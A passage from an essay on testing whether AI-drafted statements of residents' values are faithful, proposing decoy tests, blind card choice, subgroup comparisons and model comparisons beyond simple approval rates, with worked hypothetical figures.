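The changes were larger for people whose own writing seemed less confident, so those people had more to check. AI help raised a writer's apparent confidence by 18.3 points when their own paragraph had ranked in the bottom tenth for confidence, compared with 2.6 points near the top. Part of this difference may be chance, because a paragraph that readers happened to rate unusually low would tend to be followed by one they rated higher, whoever wrote it.

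Röttger and colleagues also found that approval can fall when accuracy improves. They had the system produce several drafts and select the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's own position. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but people then preferred the AI's text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The selected drafts also came across as less clear and confident, which is a fair reason to like them less. Still, a county choosing between the two versions of the chatbot by approval rate alone would have chosen the one that exaggerated more.

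### When people say no

Defenders of approval can reply that people do reject bad drafts. Participants in the British study preferred their own paragraph outright in about 16% of cases. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), people compared their self-ratings with ratings an AI had inferred from records of their work. In 24% of 411 comparisons, they settled on something between the two. One participant asked whether a rating was based on 75 examples or only one or two. Seeing the evidence seems to help people dispute a description.

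An approval check can also teach people something about themselves. One woman in *AI and My Values* had said that caring for nature was very like her, but the model gave her a low score for it. After reading the model's reasons, she said she cared a lot but did little about it, and thought the distinction fair. A man who got the same score rejected it, because he thought his talk of meditation should have shown how much nature meant to him. Both compared the model's account with their own view of themselves, which is what an approval check is meant to make people do. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), participants who discussed their taste in pictures with an AI interviewer also reported understanding their own preferences better.

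A feeling of insight is weak evidence on its own, since Forer's students probably had it too. If Denise, the care worker, says "Yes, that's it" to *independence*, the description should also explain something she hadn't mentioned, such as why she knocks on open doors. It should still seem right to her a few weeks later, but by then she might be sure that *independence* was her own word. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people misremember which ideas and texts they produced with AI and which without. Her past conduct is therefore a better check than her memory.

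If Charles Taylor is right that putting a value into words can change it, the text should match the view Denise holds at the end of the interview, even if she would have said something different beforehand. The interview should also leave her able to reach a different view.

### Standards stronger than approval

An organiser who wants to know whether a text is the participant's own can ask for more than a yes.

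| Standard | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The text keeps the person's conditions and exceptions | Someone who hasn't seen the text lists every condition in the interview, then counts how many the text includes |
| The text would have differed if the person's view had differed | Change one answer in the transcript, have the model draft again, and see whether the text changes to match |
| The person can tell the text from other people's | Show it among texts drafted for strangers |
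| The person can change or withdraw the text | Check that requested changes appear, and that a withdrawn text also leaves any summary based on it |

The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card approved a text that fails the first standard, since it leaves out her condition about fellow Christians.

The second standard is the easiest to test, since it needs no participants. Joe had typed that the staff "just read it back to her". The county could change this to "she couldn't make head or tail of it" and have the model write the draft again. If the model produces the same sentence about clear information and support, its first draft did not depend on the most important thing Joe said. This tests only the drafting, but volunteers could help test the interview as well by playing residents with slightly different complaints.

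Control over the text is worth having for its own sake, but organisers shouldn't assume that people who leave it unchanged agree with it. Most people in the British study changed nothing, not even things they said they would object to.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose another standard for AI agents that take part in group decisions on someone's behalf. The agent should lead the group to the same outcome as the person would have. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) similarly tests whether agents can recover people's preferences on proposals those people haven't rated. Both are demanding tests of prediction, but a record could pass the first and still leave out Joe's reason if the group would have reached the same decision without it.

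### Own cards and strangers' cards

To illustrate the third standard, suppose 400 residents each take a decoy test in which they read two cards, one drafted for them and one drafted for a stranger, in random order and without labels. They approve 95% of their own cards and 80% of the strangers', a difference of only 15 points. The chance that an approved card is the resident's own is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, which is barely better than chance. A rejection is more informative, because the chance that a rejected card is a stranger's is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%.

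The 80% approval might be honest, since neighbours share many values. The decoys should therefore come from residents who gave different answers to a few fixed-choice questions, such as whether officials should be able to overrule the software. An editor should also remove details like Joe's sister, or Joe could recognise his card without reading what it says about his values. The high approval of merged values cards can't be used to predict how residents would respond to these decoys, because a model had picked those strangers' cards for their similarity.

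A blind choice avoids acquiescence altogether, because there is nothing to say yes to. Each resident picks their own card from four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. If a share *k* of residents recognise their card and the rest guess, then

share correct = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

If 55% choose correctly, *k* is 40%.

*AI and My Values* used a method close to a decoy test. For each of five questions, its 20 participants read four unlabelled answers that AI had written in their name, and rated how much each was "like me" from 1 to 6.

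| What the AI worked from | Wealth | Community or individual freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's values questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Values opposite to the participant's | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

These results are encouraging because people clearly preferred answers based on their own words or values to random ones. But random answers still got middling scores, and some participants explained that they were nice or general enough to suit anyone. One participant gave top marks to both his own answer and its supposed opposite because he agreed with parts of each. The ratings also mix opinion with style, and an answer based on random values is easier to reject than one based on a real neighbour's card. The participants were in their twenties, mostly students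 or graduates, and came from the researchers' own networks, so the study can't show whether people who struggle with words would do as well.

### Comparing groups of people

The county could find out by splitting its results by schooling. Suppose half of the 400 residents have degrees and half left school at 16.

| | Approve own card | Approve stranger's card | Gap | Pick own card from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
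| Degree | 94% | 69% | 25 points | 70% |
| Left school at 16 | 96% | 91% | 5 points | 40% |
| Everyone | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 55% |

Judged by approval alone, the chatbot serves the school-leavers slightly better. The blind choice suggests the opposite, since the formula above implies that 60% of graduates recognise their card, compared with 20% of school-leavers. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the 30-point difference in correct choices is about plus or minus nine points. With 20 in each group it would be about 29, so a small pilot could easily give a misleading result.

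A low score could mean that the school-leavers' cards are vague or wrong, or that they are good but hard to read and compare. To find out which, the county could give independent readers each resident's transcript and the same four cards. If the readers match school-leavers' transcripts to the right cards as often as they do graduates', the cards are specific enough and the county should try reading them aloud to residents. If the readers also struggle, the problem is probably in the interview or the draft.

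To test the effect of first language, the county should compare people with similar schooling, because immigrants may have more or less of it than their neighbours. Better still, it could randomly assign bilingual residents to an interview in their stronger or weaker language, then have them all make the blind choice in their stronger language. Lower scores after interviews in the weaker language would show that information was lost before the residents read any cards.

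### Comparing two models

The county could also give every transcript to two models. One might write that Joe wants "clear information", and the other that he wants "someone who can change the decision". Suppose independent readers find that the two drafts would require the county to do different things in 80 of 200 cases, and that the resident approves both drafts in 60 of those 80. Then for 30% of residents, the county can't use approval to choose between two texts that would lead to different policies.

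Both drafts may be partly right, so the county should ask these residents to choose between the consequences. For example, it could ask Joe whether he would choose clearer letters or an appeals officer if it could afford only one this year. His answer would show which draft is closer to what matters most to him, and he can give it without being good at editing.

Each resident should judge both models, because some people give higher marks than others. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), participants rated personality profiles from a questionnaire and from a chatbot at about 4 out of 5 each, and those who thought one was accurate tended to think the same of the other. If both models get 95% approval but residents recognise their own cards 65% of the time with one and 45% with the other, the county should choose the first, after checking that its lead also holds among school-leavers and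 second-language speakers.

The county can be somewhat more confident where the models agree. *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring* used seven models to rate people's personalities from their own words. The models' ratings differed, and their average matched people's self-reports better than single models' ratings did. But averaging removes only the errors that models don't share. All three models in the British study made writers seem more confident and more extreme than their own words had, so two matching drafts of Joe's complaint could be wrong in the same way.
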